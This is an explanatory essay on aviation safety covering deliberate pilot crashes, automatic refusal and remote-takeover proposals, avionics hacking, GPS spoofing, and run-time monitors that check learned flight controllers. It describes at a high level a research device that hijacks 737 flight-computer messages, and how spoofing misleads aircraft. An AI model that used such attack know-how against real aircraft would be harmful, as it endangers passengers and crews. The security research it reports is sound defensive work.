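Some rough figures show how much independence matters. Suppose a fault steers an aircraft towards terrain once in 100,000 flight hours, and the crew does not notice without a warning. On a two-hour flight that begins with a working TAWS, the FAA's limit allows a chance of about 2 in 10,000 that the system has failed silently. If crews also fail to act on 1 in 100 genuine warnings, the crash rate is:

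10⁻⁵ × (0.0002 + 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Nearly all of that comes from the crews. A perfect automatic pull-up would reduce the rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, close to the certification limit for a catastrophic failure. But if the original fault also gives the terrain system a false position that hides the danger, neither the warning nor the pull-up activates, and the rate returns to 10⁻⁵.

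## Deliberate crashes by pilots and proposals to let the aircraft refuse

A terrain warning helps only a pilot who is trying to avoid the ground. A few airline pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft, and nothing on board could stop them.

Airliners give pilots final authority because automation can be wrong. Before the Turkish Airlines crash, two crews landed safely with the same faulty altimeter because they could disconnect the autothrottle. The first Lion Air crew to face MCAS survived because the captain could cut power to the trim. But the same authority lets a malicious pilot switch off or overpower systems that might prevent a crash. Giving computers final authority would stop a malicious pilot from crashing the aircraft, but it would also stop an honest pilot from rescuing it from a faulty computer. The choice would be easier if the aircraft could detect a pilot's intent,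 but the same turn of a knob can be part of a normal landing, a mistake or an attack.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit three minutes after the aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet. The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) describes how the co-pilot changed the selected altitude to 100 feet within half a minute of being left alone. The autopilot switched to open descent, the engines went to idle and the aircraft began descending towards the Alps.

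The co-pilot later raised the selected speed in steps to 350 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The descent averaged about 3,500 feet per minute, which is fast but not unusual for an airliner. The selector panel accepts all of these values, and the flight stayed within the limits of envelope protection. The autopilot remained engaged until the end, and the investigators found no system fault that could have contributed.

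A controller noticed the descent and called the aircraft almost three minutes after it began. Civil and military controllers kept calling on several frequencies, and the crew of another aircraft also tried, but nobody answered. The voice recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, finally, violent blows. The blows did not break the door open, because manufacturers had strengthened it after 2001 to keep hijackers out. The terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds. The aircraft hit a mountainside at about 1,550 metres, ten minutes after the descent began, and everyone aboard died.

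The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet show it. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times while alone, during a descent ordered by controllers. A display might have alerted a controller to the 100-foot selection on the second flight almost three minutes before the first unanswered call, but the controller could not have used it to cancel the selection. The French air force sent up a fighter, but it took off seven minutes after the crash.

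### Medical checks and a second person in the cockpit

The BEA concluded that medical certification was the main safeguard that failed. It relied on pilots to report a decline in their own health between examinations. The co-pilot had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009 and flew under a waiver that would be cancelled if he relapsed. Symptoms returned in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but none of the doctors involved informed an aviation authority. The airline never received some of the co-pilot's sick notes. Colleagues had noticed nothing worrying, and instructors rated the co-pilot's flying above standard.

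According to the BEA, fear of losing the right to fly probably discouraged the co-pilot from reporting the illness. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for training, and the airline's insurance offered a single payment of €58,799 if a pilot became permanently unfit to fly. German rules also left doctors unsure when public safety outweighed a patient's confidentiality.

Since February 2021, European rules have required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before they start work and to give them access to a support programme. The EU also began requiring doctors to report pilots' serious mental health problems, according to *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian account of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The FAA has tried to make it easier for pilots to be honest about their mental health. It now lets them fly while taking a wider range of psychiatric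 drugs and has shortened the wait before they can return to work after seeking treatment, according to Newsbomb's *Πιλότοι*, a Greek account of the same article.

These two approaches can work against each other. Pilots may avoid a doctor they expect to report their illness, but they have less reason to hide it if they expect to be back at work in a few months. The FAA's approach seems better suited to someone in the Germanwings co-pilot's position, although deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether either approach has prevented one.

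The co-pilot had waited to be alone, so EASA also recommended that at least two people, including a qualified pilot, stay in the cockpit throughout a flight (Dagens PS, *Stora hotet mot flygsäkerheten*). US airlines already did this by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left.

In 2016, EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, including how well it screened and supported its pilots. Lufthansa and its subsidiaries, including Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. Critics of the practice argued that it made the cockpit door open more often and stay open longer, which weakened the protection against hijackers. The stand-in usually could not fly the aircraft, and an airline might know less about a new cabin attendant than about its pilots.

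Those are real costs, but nobody had measured them against the benefit. When a Japan Airlines captain tried to crash a DC-8 on approach to Tokyo in 1982, the rest of the cockpit crew fought back, and 150 of the 174 people aboard survived. A second person does not always succeed. The NTSB attributed the 1999 EgyptAir 990 crash, which killed 217 people, to a relief first officer's control inputs, which the captain had returned to the cockpit in time to oppose. (Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault.)

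### Flydubai 1073

Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that the co-pilot of a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 attacked the captain with the aircraft's emergency axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026. According to the attorney-general's findings of 9 October, reported in *UAE Probe Uncovers Shocking Details of Flydubai Cockpit Attack Plot* (Pavithran, 2026), the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, planned to seize control and fly into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion airport. The prosecutors say that the suspect confessed in front of a lawyer and claimed to have acted alone, and that the captain's head injuries match the axe. They are still looking for possible accomplices, and no court has tested the allegations.

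The captain resisted. A pilot who was travelling to fly the return flight became suspicious, entered the cockpit and saw the attack. A cabin attendant and several passengers helped this pilot free the captain and restrain the suspect. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

NPR's *FlyDubai attacker intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport, investigation finds* (2026) reports a slightly different account by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who had spoken to the injured captain. Netanyahu said the captain opened the door and passengers rushed in. In both accounts, the outcome depended on people who happened to be close by and on a spare crew that most flights do not carry. Everyone aboard survived, 172 people according to the airline and 174 according to Reuters' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September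 pilot crash attempt* (2026).

During the attack, the aircraft lost more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds, according to Flightradar24 data cited by NPR. Passengers described a drop of about 17,000 feet, according to AFP's *Flydubai to resume Israel flights on December 3 after suspension of services* (2026). The lower figure is an average descent of more than 28,000 feet per minute, eight times the rate on the Germanwings flight. At that rate, the aircraft would have reached the ground about 43 seconds later if it still had 20,000 feet below it.

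The cause of the dive remains in dispute. The co-pilot may have pushed the nose down on purpose, or the struggle may have moved the controls. The October findings do not settle this, and the prosecutors were still examining recordings and technical reports. Gulf News' *GCAA commends flydubai Captain Machchhar Smit, crew and passengers after FZ1073 incident* reports that the UAE's aviation authority declined to discuss details before the investigation ends. A dive so far from Tel Aviv does not fit the alleged plan to hit the terminal, which makes an accidental push plausible. But an attacker losing the fight could have changed the plan.

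Authorities in both countries call the incident an attempted terrorist attack. Netanyahu said the co-pilot had got through a "loophole" in Israel's background checks, since Israel bars pilots from countries with which it has no diplomatic relations. Dagens PS reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Oman Air had earlier barred the suspect from flying and moved them to an office job and a deradicalisation programme. Flydubai later hired the suspect as a pilot. If that is right, then as with Germanwings, somebody outside the cockpit knew of the danger but the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Mental health reforms would not have closed this gap. Israel has since tightened its vetting and nationality rules for foreign crews, and flydubai resumed its Israel flights on 3 December.

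### Counting deliberate crashes

The American transport security specialists Jenkins and Butterworth (2023) documented six airline crashes that pilots caused deliberately over 40 years, a period with more than a billion flights. At that rate per flight, 2025 traffic levels would mean roughly one such crash every four years.

In October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published a count of deaths that used a looser standard of proof. It found that at least 800 people had died since 2005 in crashes that US officials suspected or had confirmed were deliberate. The table lists the four crashes named in Arvinte's account, along with LAM Mozambique 470. The newspaper probably counted that crash too, because including it brings the total to 814.

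| Crash | Deaths | Position of the official investigation |
|---|---|---|
| LAM Mozambique 470 (2013) | 33 | Deliberate |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 (2014) | 239 | Cause unknown; the 2018 report could not exclude interference by a third party |
| Germanwings 9525 (2015) | 150 | Deliberate |
| China Eastern 5735 (2022) | 132 | No final report |
| Air India 171 (2025) | 260 | No final report as of October 2026 |

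Malaysian, Chinese and Indian investigators have not accepted the American view of the three crashes they are responsible for investigating. Those crashes account for more than three-quarters of the deaths in the table. A group of Indian pilots disputes that a pilot's actions caused the Air India crash. Newsbomb reports that the investigators of that crash told a court they were considering a range of factors and carrying out a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind. They expected to finish a draft of the final report in October. *800 Lives Lost*, an article on AirlineRatings.com, also gives a total of about 800 deaths, for 2014 to 2025, but that total depends on confirmation that the Air India crash was deliberate.

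The figure of 800 therefore reflects American suspicions as much as proven cases. Even so, deliberate crashes have probably become a larger share of airline deaths, because other causes have declined. Arvinte reports that deaths in commercial aviation fell by 35 per cent between 2005 and 2025 while flights increased by 37 per cent. Thomas Anthony, who directs the aviation safety and security programme at the University of Southern California, told the newspaper that a faulty cockpit system with a comparable record would have caused general alarm. The MAX supports his argument, since regulators grounded it after two crashes. But they could identify a part to change, and it is harder to design an aircraft that a malicious pilot cannot crash.

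### Four ways to take control from a pilot

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush promised to look for technology that would let air traffic controllers take over an aircraft in distress and land it by remote control.

In 2006, Boeing obtained a patent for what became known as the uninterruptible autopilot. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* describes how the system would detect a security breach, cut the cockpit off from the controls and hand the aircraft to a certified pilot on the ground over an encrypted satellite link. Nobody in the cockpit could then switch it off. Boeing says it has never installed the system on a commercial aircraft.

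Honeywell's automatic terrain avoidance would take less control from the pilots, overriding them only when the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Boeing's plans for its next new airliner are more modest still. People familiar with them told the *Wall Street Journal* that pilots would keep the final say, but that new automatic safeguards might make it harder to crash the aircraft, accidentally or deliberately. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, the only system in the table already in service, takes over for a pilot who cannot fly.

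| System | Trigger | Last word | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterruptible autopilot | Detected security breach | Computers and a pilot on the ground | The crew cannot cancel a false activation |
| Remote takeover by controllers | A decision on the ground | Whoever controls the link | Slow to start, and open to misuse |
| Terrain refusal | A path about to meet the ground | Computers, while the danger lasts | Depends on correct position and map data; does not land the aircraft |
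| Boeing's next airliner, as reported | Not public | Pilots | A determined pilot may still get past it |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, or signs that the pilot is incapacitated | Pilot | No help against a pilot who is conscious and hostile |

A system triggered by an intruder would have had little to detect on the Germanwings flight, because the co-pilot was entitled to be in the cockpit. Controllers had just over seven minutes between their first unanswered call and the crash. In that time, someone would have had to rule out a radio fault or a medical emergency, obtain permission, connect to the aircraft and steer it away from the mountains. This might just have been possible with a well-practised procedure. The flydubai aircraft's dive took less time than a controller would need to ask what was happening.

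Terrain refusal does not need to know what the pilot intends. When the warning began on the Germanwings flight, the aircraft was moving at roughly 190 metres per second. Ignoring drag and engine power, slowing to 120 metres per second in a climb would have gained:

(190² − 120²) / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 1,100 metres

An automatic pull-up might therefore have cleared the slope, but the co-pilot would still have been alone at the controls, with fuel for well over an hour. The system would have had to keep refusing dangerous commands until somebody else got into the cockpit, or else fly to an airport and land. If it landed the aircraft without letting the co-pilot intervene, it would be an uninterruptible autopilot with a better way of deciding when to take over.

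The refusal would also be least effective at protecting an airport terminal, the flydubai suspect's alleged target. Terminals stand close to runways, where every arriving aircraft has to fly low, so the software would have only seconds to distinguish an attack from a badly flown landing.

### Autoland and incapacitated pilots

Automatic takeover is already practical when the pilot does not resist. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which is installed on business and private aircraft but not airliners, starts when someone aboard presses a button or when the system detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses a nearby airport based on runway length, weather and the fuel needed to get there, announces its plans by radio, then lands and stops the aircraft. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and Mint reports that more than 2,000 aircraft now have it.

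Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The low cabin pressure automatically triggered Autoland, which broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious. They were over mountains with ice in the clouds and could not be sure how long they would stay alert, so they let the system continue, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

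The flight was a success for Autoland, but the system had wrongly inferred from a sensor that the crew was incapacitated. The mistake did no harm because taking over was a reasonable response anyway, and the pilots could have cancelled Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot. A similar system might have saved the people on the Citation that crashed in Virginia in 2023, and an airliner version could have landed the Helios 737 before its fuel ran out. However, a hostile pilot could also cancel the system. If pilots had no way to cancel it, a mistaken diagnosis would leave a capable crew unable to take back control.

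### Objections and replies

A remote takeover system needs a data link to the flight controls. An intruder who gained access to it could threaten many aircraft at once, whereas a malicious pilot can crash only one. Mint and accounts of the *Wall Street Journal* article both give hacking as a main reason airlines never adopted the idea. Encryption does not protect against a stolen key or a corrupt operator. Terrain refusal avoids much of this problem because the onboard computer can work without accepting commands from the ground. It still needs position data, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

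False activation is already the main objection to automatic pull-ups on airliners, and it is even harder to justify when the aim is to stop malicious pilots. Jenkins and Butterworth's figures imply at most about six deliberate crashes per billion flights, while Bateman's target would allow 1,000 unwanted manoeuvres over the same number of flights. If more than 1 in 167 of those manoeuvres ended in a crash, the system would cause more crashes than the deliberate ones it prevented.

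A safeguard against malicious pilots could itself cause crashes, even if it met the certification limit for catastrophic failures of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that rate, one such failure condition would cause two crashes per billion two-hour flights, a third of the number that a perfect safeguard could prevent. Real systems usually do better than the limit. A system that refused to fly into terrain would also prevent some accidental crashes, so a brief intervention is much easier to justify than a permanent takeover, which does little for a crew that has made a mistake.

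Some emergencies require a pilot to do what the software would forbid. In January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost power in both engines after hitting geese, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. Terrain warnings sounded, but the captain rightly did not follow them, because pulling up without engine power would have stalled the aircraft. All 155 people aboard survived. In 1988, a TACA crew safely landed a Boeing 737 without engine power on a grass strip beside a levee near New Orleans, a site that no runway database would have contained.

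Designers could write exceptions for cases like these, such as switching off the refusal when both engines have failed. But each exception removes some of the protection, because software cannot determine what caused an emergency. Refusal also has physical limits. India's preliminary report found that both engines of the Air India aircraft lost their fuel supply within seconds of take-off. Whatever the reason, no software could have kept the aircraft flying without thrust at that height.

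Remote takeover would also require deciding who could take control. The flydubai aircraft was American-built, belonged to an Emirati airline, carried mostly Israeli passengers and landed in Saudi Arabia. At least four governments could have claimed an interest in controlling it, and some might not trust the others with that power. Requiring two organisations to agree would reduce the chance of misuse, but it would also use up the few minutes available. Giving a ground station final authority would still leave the risk of a malicious insider. The remote pilot would need the same medical checks and vetting as an airline pilot, and could have access to more than one aircraft.

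Refusal software is also harder to add to older designs than to fly-by-wire aircraft. A system that overruled a 737's pilot would need a way to disconnect or overpower the column's mechanical link to the elevator controls, and if that mechanism failed, it could leave an honest crew with no elevator control.

### Keeping two pilots

For now, the industry relies mainly on a second pilot. Boeing told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would design its next new aircraft for two pilots, and its chief safety officer explains the company's position in the Air Line Pilot Podcast's *Inside Boeing's Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann*. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes with the newspaper, but people familiar with its executives' private discussions say they have talked about such crashes as a leading cause of airline deaths.

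Airbus has worked on plans to let one pilot rest while the other flies alone in cruise. Boeing executives discussed the danger of leaving a malicious pilot alone in the cockpit. Mike Whitaker, who led the FAA under President Biden, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this risk defeats the whole concept. Airbus says it supports a two-pilot cockpit and wants to use technology to make flying safer. In 2025, an EASA study concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two.

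## Tampering with flight computers and navigation signals

Pilots may not notice if somebody outside the cockpit has altered the data they rely on. Nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that fly and navigate an aircraft, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office. False satellite navigation signals, however, reach airliners every day, mostly as a side effect of wars.

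### Three networks on one aircraft

A modern airliner's computers are divided into three groups, or domains. The control domain includes the flight control computers, the autopilot and the flight management computer. The airline domain handles the operator's business, such as maintenance records and crew documents. The passenger domain runs the films and the Wi-Fi. Designers separate the three so that someone who breaks into the entertainment system cannot reach the autopilot.

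The separation cannot be total, because the map on a seat-back screen needs the aircraft's position. Joel Otto, an executive at the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, told Smithsonian Magazine that such links carry data to the cabin but not back. Firewalls and other layers of protection add further security. Otto's company sells this equipment, and outsiders can rarely test it.

In 2019, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive argued that flaws he had found in some of the Boeing 787's software could be one step towards breaking into the aircraft's critical systems. Schneier writes in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* that Santamarta had no 787 to test and could not tell whether other barriers would stop an intruder. Boeing said they would.

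### Why an older data bus trusts any sender

Domains keep outsiders away from the control computers, but they do little against a device already connected to those computers. The computers exchange messages over wires called data buses. The 737 uses a type called ARINC 429, which dates from 1977. Each bus has one transmitter and one or more receivers, so a receiver can identify the sender only by the wire the message arrived on. The message contains a label for the type of data and a simple check for accidental corruption, but nothing that proves who sent it. This design was reasonable when the manufacturer had installed all the equipment on the wire.

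Message authentication would prove that a message came from a genuine sender. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Adding this to an old aircraft is expensive because the manufacturer would have to change and recertify the computers at both ends. The messages also have little room for a code, and airlines would have to keep the keys secret for decades.

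Other aircraft have similar weaknesses. In 2019, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in an alert, *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, that a person with unsupervised access to an aircraft could feed false data into a CAN bus, another common type of data bus.

### The 2026 study of the Boeing 737

In August 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College presented an attack of this kind at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. They had built a test bench from genuine 737 parts and software. Homeland Security News Wire's *Researchers Use a Physical Device to Take Over Electronics* describes a small device that took over communication between the flight management computer and the unit on which pilots enter and read the route. An attacker would need brief physical access to install it. With the device, the researchers could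 change the route and the weight, balance and temperature figures used for take-off, and hide signs of the changes from the pilots.

False take-off data may be more dangerous than a false route. An aircraft that is heavier than the weight in its computer needs more speed and more runway than the crew planned for, and the pilots may find out only when little runway is left. A false route gives them more time. As described earlier, a 737 that has not begun its final approach stops descending at the altitude set on the selector panel, whatever the stored route contains. The study altered the route but not the aircraft's calculated position, so the terrain warning should also still work.

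The researchers demonstrated the device but never tried it on a live aircraft, and IBTimes UK's *Boeing 737 Blind Spot Could Let Hackers Redirect Autopilot* reports that the work behind it took more than a decade. They did not consider it "a threat of imminent concern" and still fly on 737s. Ryan (2026), writing for AVweb, adds that pilots could take manual control and that other cockpit displays would still show some correct information, but these safeguards help only if the crew suspects something is wrong.

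The team told Boeing about the weakness in 2020 and later demonstrated the attack in a Boeing laboratory. Boeing replied that protections in the aircraft and its surroundings "significantly limit the feasibility and risk of real-world attacks". The researchers say nobody has told them of a technical fix. They propose blocking the access point, adding software that detects tampering, improving electrical isolation between systems and, eventually, authenticating the messages.

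Boeing is probably right that few people could carry out such an attack. But airport security does less to stop insiders, since mechanics and ground staff have legitimate reasons to be near the aircraft. Closing the access point is cheap compared with redesigning the bus. The FAA ordered a similar measure in February 2026, when it required locks on the network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

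### Jamming and spoofing

Someone can interfere with an aircraft's satellite navigation without physical access to the aircraft. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals sent by satellites more than 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are very weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make it calculate a false position or time. Armed forces cause most of this interference to confuse drones and missiles, but it also affects airliners flying through the area.

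Jamming is usually obvious to the crew. Spoofing is more dangerous because it is harder to spot, according to EASA's July bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). No cockpit alert distinguishes between the two. The false data can also spread to the clocks, the navigation display and the terrain warning system, and the effects can last after the aircraft has left the affected area.

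The figures below come from IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), which uses flight data from over 300 operators, and from bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026), a Latvian news article.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases of interference in Latvian airspace (bb.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
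| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

Losses of signal levelled off in 2025. Airlines' reports to IATA of spoofing rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67 per cent, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Latvia had 379 cases from January to April 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but Finland received 421 reports in January and February alone, compared with 1,704 in the whole of 2025.

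Boeing's own monitoring shows a much higher rate. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a senior Boeing engineer, covers 305,510 flights by 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30 per cent of the flights had symptoms of interference, and 19 per cent of those had position errors, or about 1 flight in 18 overall. Boeing's rate is probably higher than IATA's because these are long-haul aircraft, many of them on routes past conflict zones, and because Boeing counts more kinds of symptom. The equipment recovered before landing in 92 per cent of the affected flights.

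### False terrain warnings and lost trust

A false position can set off a "pull up" warning over flat land or keep the terrain warning system silent in front of a mountain. IATA lists both as ways interference could lead to controlled flight into terrain.

Obeying a false warning has its own risks. EASA describes cases in which crews climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Cockpit systems give "pull up" warnings priority over alerts about other aircraft, so a crew that climbs in response to a false warning may be alerted late to nearby traffic. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body, opens with an incident from April 2024. An aircraft already cleared to land was turning towards the runway in clear weather when it broke off its approach because of a ground proximity alert.

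The greater danger may come later, when a crew that has heard many false warnings hears a true one. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, told CNN that pilots he knows regularly get false warnings and that these are becoming normal (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Another pilot told CNN that crews sometimes switch off the terrain function to silence the warnings. On common systems, the older radio altimeter alarms still work when the terrain function is off, but they cannot detect a mountain ahead.

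Suppose that, in a million flights, 10 aircraft get a correct warning that they are about to hit terrain and 30 get a false one. One warning in four is genuine, so pilots have good reason to take each one seriously. If spoofing raises the number of false warnings to 1,000, only about one in a hundred is genuine. The equipment still detects real terrain as well as before, but pilots learn from experience that the warning is nearly always wrong.

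The earlier estimate for terrain warnings, in which a hidden navigation fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and crews fail to act on 1 in 100 genuine warnings, gave about 10⁻⁷ crashes per flight hour. If mistrust raised that failure rate to 1 in 10, the result would be:

10⁻⁵ × (0.0002 + 0.1) ≈ 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The tenfold increase is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much spoofing changes pilots' reactions. The FAA's guide to interference lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the likely effects on pilots, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. Version 1.1 of the FAA guide, issued in March 2026, gives crews more detail on the signs of interference, such as time shifts and disagreements between position sources (AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*).

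Crews can safely dismiss some terrain warnings, such as one at 35,000 feet, because no mountain is that high. On a night approach they have no such quick test, so climbing is the safer choice unless they have already confirmed their position and height by other means. European authorities planned to propose common procedures for false terrain warnings to ICAO in 2026, so that pilots and controllers would know what to expect from each other.

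### Two crashes during interference

On 14 May 2026, a Beechcraft King Air air ambulance hit a mountain ridge in New Mexico on a moonless night while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and two flight nurses died. According to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the crew reported losing GPS and asked the controller for headings. The controller requested that the military stop jamming, and normal position data resumed at 12:07 am. A minute later the pilots reported seeing their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At 12:10 the military was told it could resume jamming. The aircraft hit the ridge five minutes later, well north of a safe route to the airport.

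Jamming took away the crew's main navigation aid but does not fully explain the accident. The aircraft turned left towards high ground after the controller had told the crew to expect right turns. The airport had no working weather broadcast, which ruled out both instrument approaches and may have made it harder to set the altimeter. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that pilots had received a warning about the jamming. AOPA points out that the warning defined the area by coded coordinates and that the crew had less than an hour to prepare. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) is subject to change.

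AOPA says this was apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor, though some specialists would name the earlier crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024. That aircraft lost GPS near Grozny in Russia, failed twice to land in fog and turned back. It later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's president has since said that Russian air defence missiles exploded near it. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told CNN that without the interference the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier. There is no evidence in either case that false signals steered the aircraft into the ground.

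### Why failure rates do not describe an attack

Certification analysis calculates the probability of failures by assuming that parts fail at random and independently. An attacker undermines both assumptions. Suppose that a false position is dangerous only near mountains, where an aircraft spends 1 per cent of its flying time. A random fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours will occur near mountains once in 10 million hours. An attacker can wait until the aircraft is near mountains, which removes this hundredfold margin.

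Redundancy can be lost in the same way, because one transmitter can mislead every position source that relies on satellite signals. A receiver can often detect a single faulty satellite because its signal disagrees with the rest, but a full set of counterfeit signals can agree with one another. Murphy writes that the cross-checks in today's airliners were designed for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified".

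Unlike random faults, such as a cosmic ray corrupting a computer's memory, attackers also learn, and they can look for another weakness once engineers have corrected the first. A security weakness that took ten years to find can take much less time to exploit after somebody publishes it, so an aircraft can become less secure without any change to its parts.

### Security rules for aircraft

The aviation industry therefore has a separate process for security. RTCA in the United States publishes the main standard for this process as DO-326A, and EUROCAE in Europe publishes the matching ED-202A. Engineers first decide what they must protect and where outsiders could reach it. They rate the harm an attack could do on the same severity scale they use for failures. They also trace the paths an attacker might take and judge how difficult each would be, based on the access, knowledge and equipment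 it requires. They then add protections and test them, partly by trying to break in.

The result depends on judgement, especially about which attacks are realistic. The 737 researchers argue that earlier analyses often left out physical access because people assumed an attacker would need a lot of it. Even a careful assessment that leaves out physical access will miss weaknesses that require it.

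In the United States, the FAA still applies most of these requirements case by case through special conditions, which are extra rules for features that its general regulations were not written to cover. In June 2026, it issued them for new connected systems on the Dassault Falcon 900EX. One set covers access from outside the aircraft, including during maintenance (PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet*), and another covers access by unauthorised sources inside it (PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks*). The FAA also issued special conditions for new systems on older Boeing 757s.

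Congress told the FAA in 2018 to revise its regulations to secure avionics against unauthorised access. In August 2024, the agency proposed general rules that would require manufacturers of large aircraft to assess security risks and address the vulnerabilities they find (FLYING's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft*). As of 1 June 2026, it had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Special conditions already cover many new designs, and EASA has had a general rule since 2021, which limits the effect of the delay. GAO found that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes both match the key practices for reducing security risks. Neither process requires manufacturers to reassess every older aircraft in service.

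Europe has also extended security rules from aircraft to aviation organisations. EASA's Part-IS requires these organisations to identify and control information security risks, and to detect and report incidents. It has applied to manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control since February 2026. It covers the people who handle an aircraft's data and equipment, whose actions design rules cannot control.

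Signed software loading protects aircraft programs, which are among the most valuable targets. The manufacturer calculates a digital fingerprint of each new program and signs it with a private key. Before installing the program, the aircraft or its loading equipment checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if even one bit has changed. Older checksums catch accidental damage, but a person who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A signature cannot protect against a stolen key or a genuine program with a mistake in it, such as the A320 software that airlines had to remove in 2025. It would not have stopped the 737 device either, because the device changed messages between computers without altering their software.

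### Navigation that does not depend on satellites

Receivers can become harder to spoof. Europe's Galileo satellites can authenticate their messages, and engineers are working on antennas that reject signals from the wrong direction. Murphy expects the first certifiable standard for a new generation of receivers in early 2027, but sees a limit to how robust satellite navigation can become. Authentication, for example, does not prevent jamming. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future.

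Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations, without any outside signal, so a transmitter on the ground cannot affect it directly. But its error grows with time. A system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour will be half a mile out after 30 minutes, which is acceptable in cruise but not on an approach between mountains. IATA found that satellite receivers often take longer than 30 minutes to recover from interference. Many aircraft correct the drift with satellite data, so a false satellite position can corrupt the inertial one unless the software checks the data first.

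Radio beacons on the ground give aircraft another independent position fix, and instrument landing systems guide them to the runway without satellites. Attackers could also interfere with these signals, but would have to do so separately. EASA wants governments to keep this older equipment running, and tells crews to compare their satellite position and time with other sources. Drones often have fewer alternatives to satellite navigation. The US Department of the Interior (2026) warned in July that interference can disable obstacle avoidance and geofencing, the software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas.

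Airlines have already found that they need the ground equipment. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its landing aids.

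## Bounding learned flight software with a simpler monitor

Nobody can yet show that a large learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training, will act correctly in every situation. Engineers therefore pair it with a simple program that checks each command before it reaches the control surfaces, and passes it on only if the aircraft could still recover afterwards. They call this run-time assurance. They hope it will catch a bad command without their knowing what caused it, much as a crew can check a satellite position against a radio beacon without knowing what corrupted it.

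### Why training breaks the chain of requirements

Engineers can trace ordinary code back to written requirements, but they can't do this for a neural network, the usual form of a learned controller. The network multiplies its inputs by thousands or millions of stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results in layers. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples or, in reinforcement learning, until the controller scores well in a simulator. Because engineers don't choose the weights individually, reviewers can't check the reason for each one.

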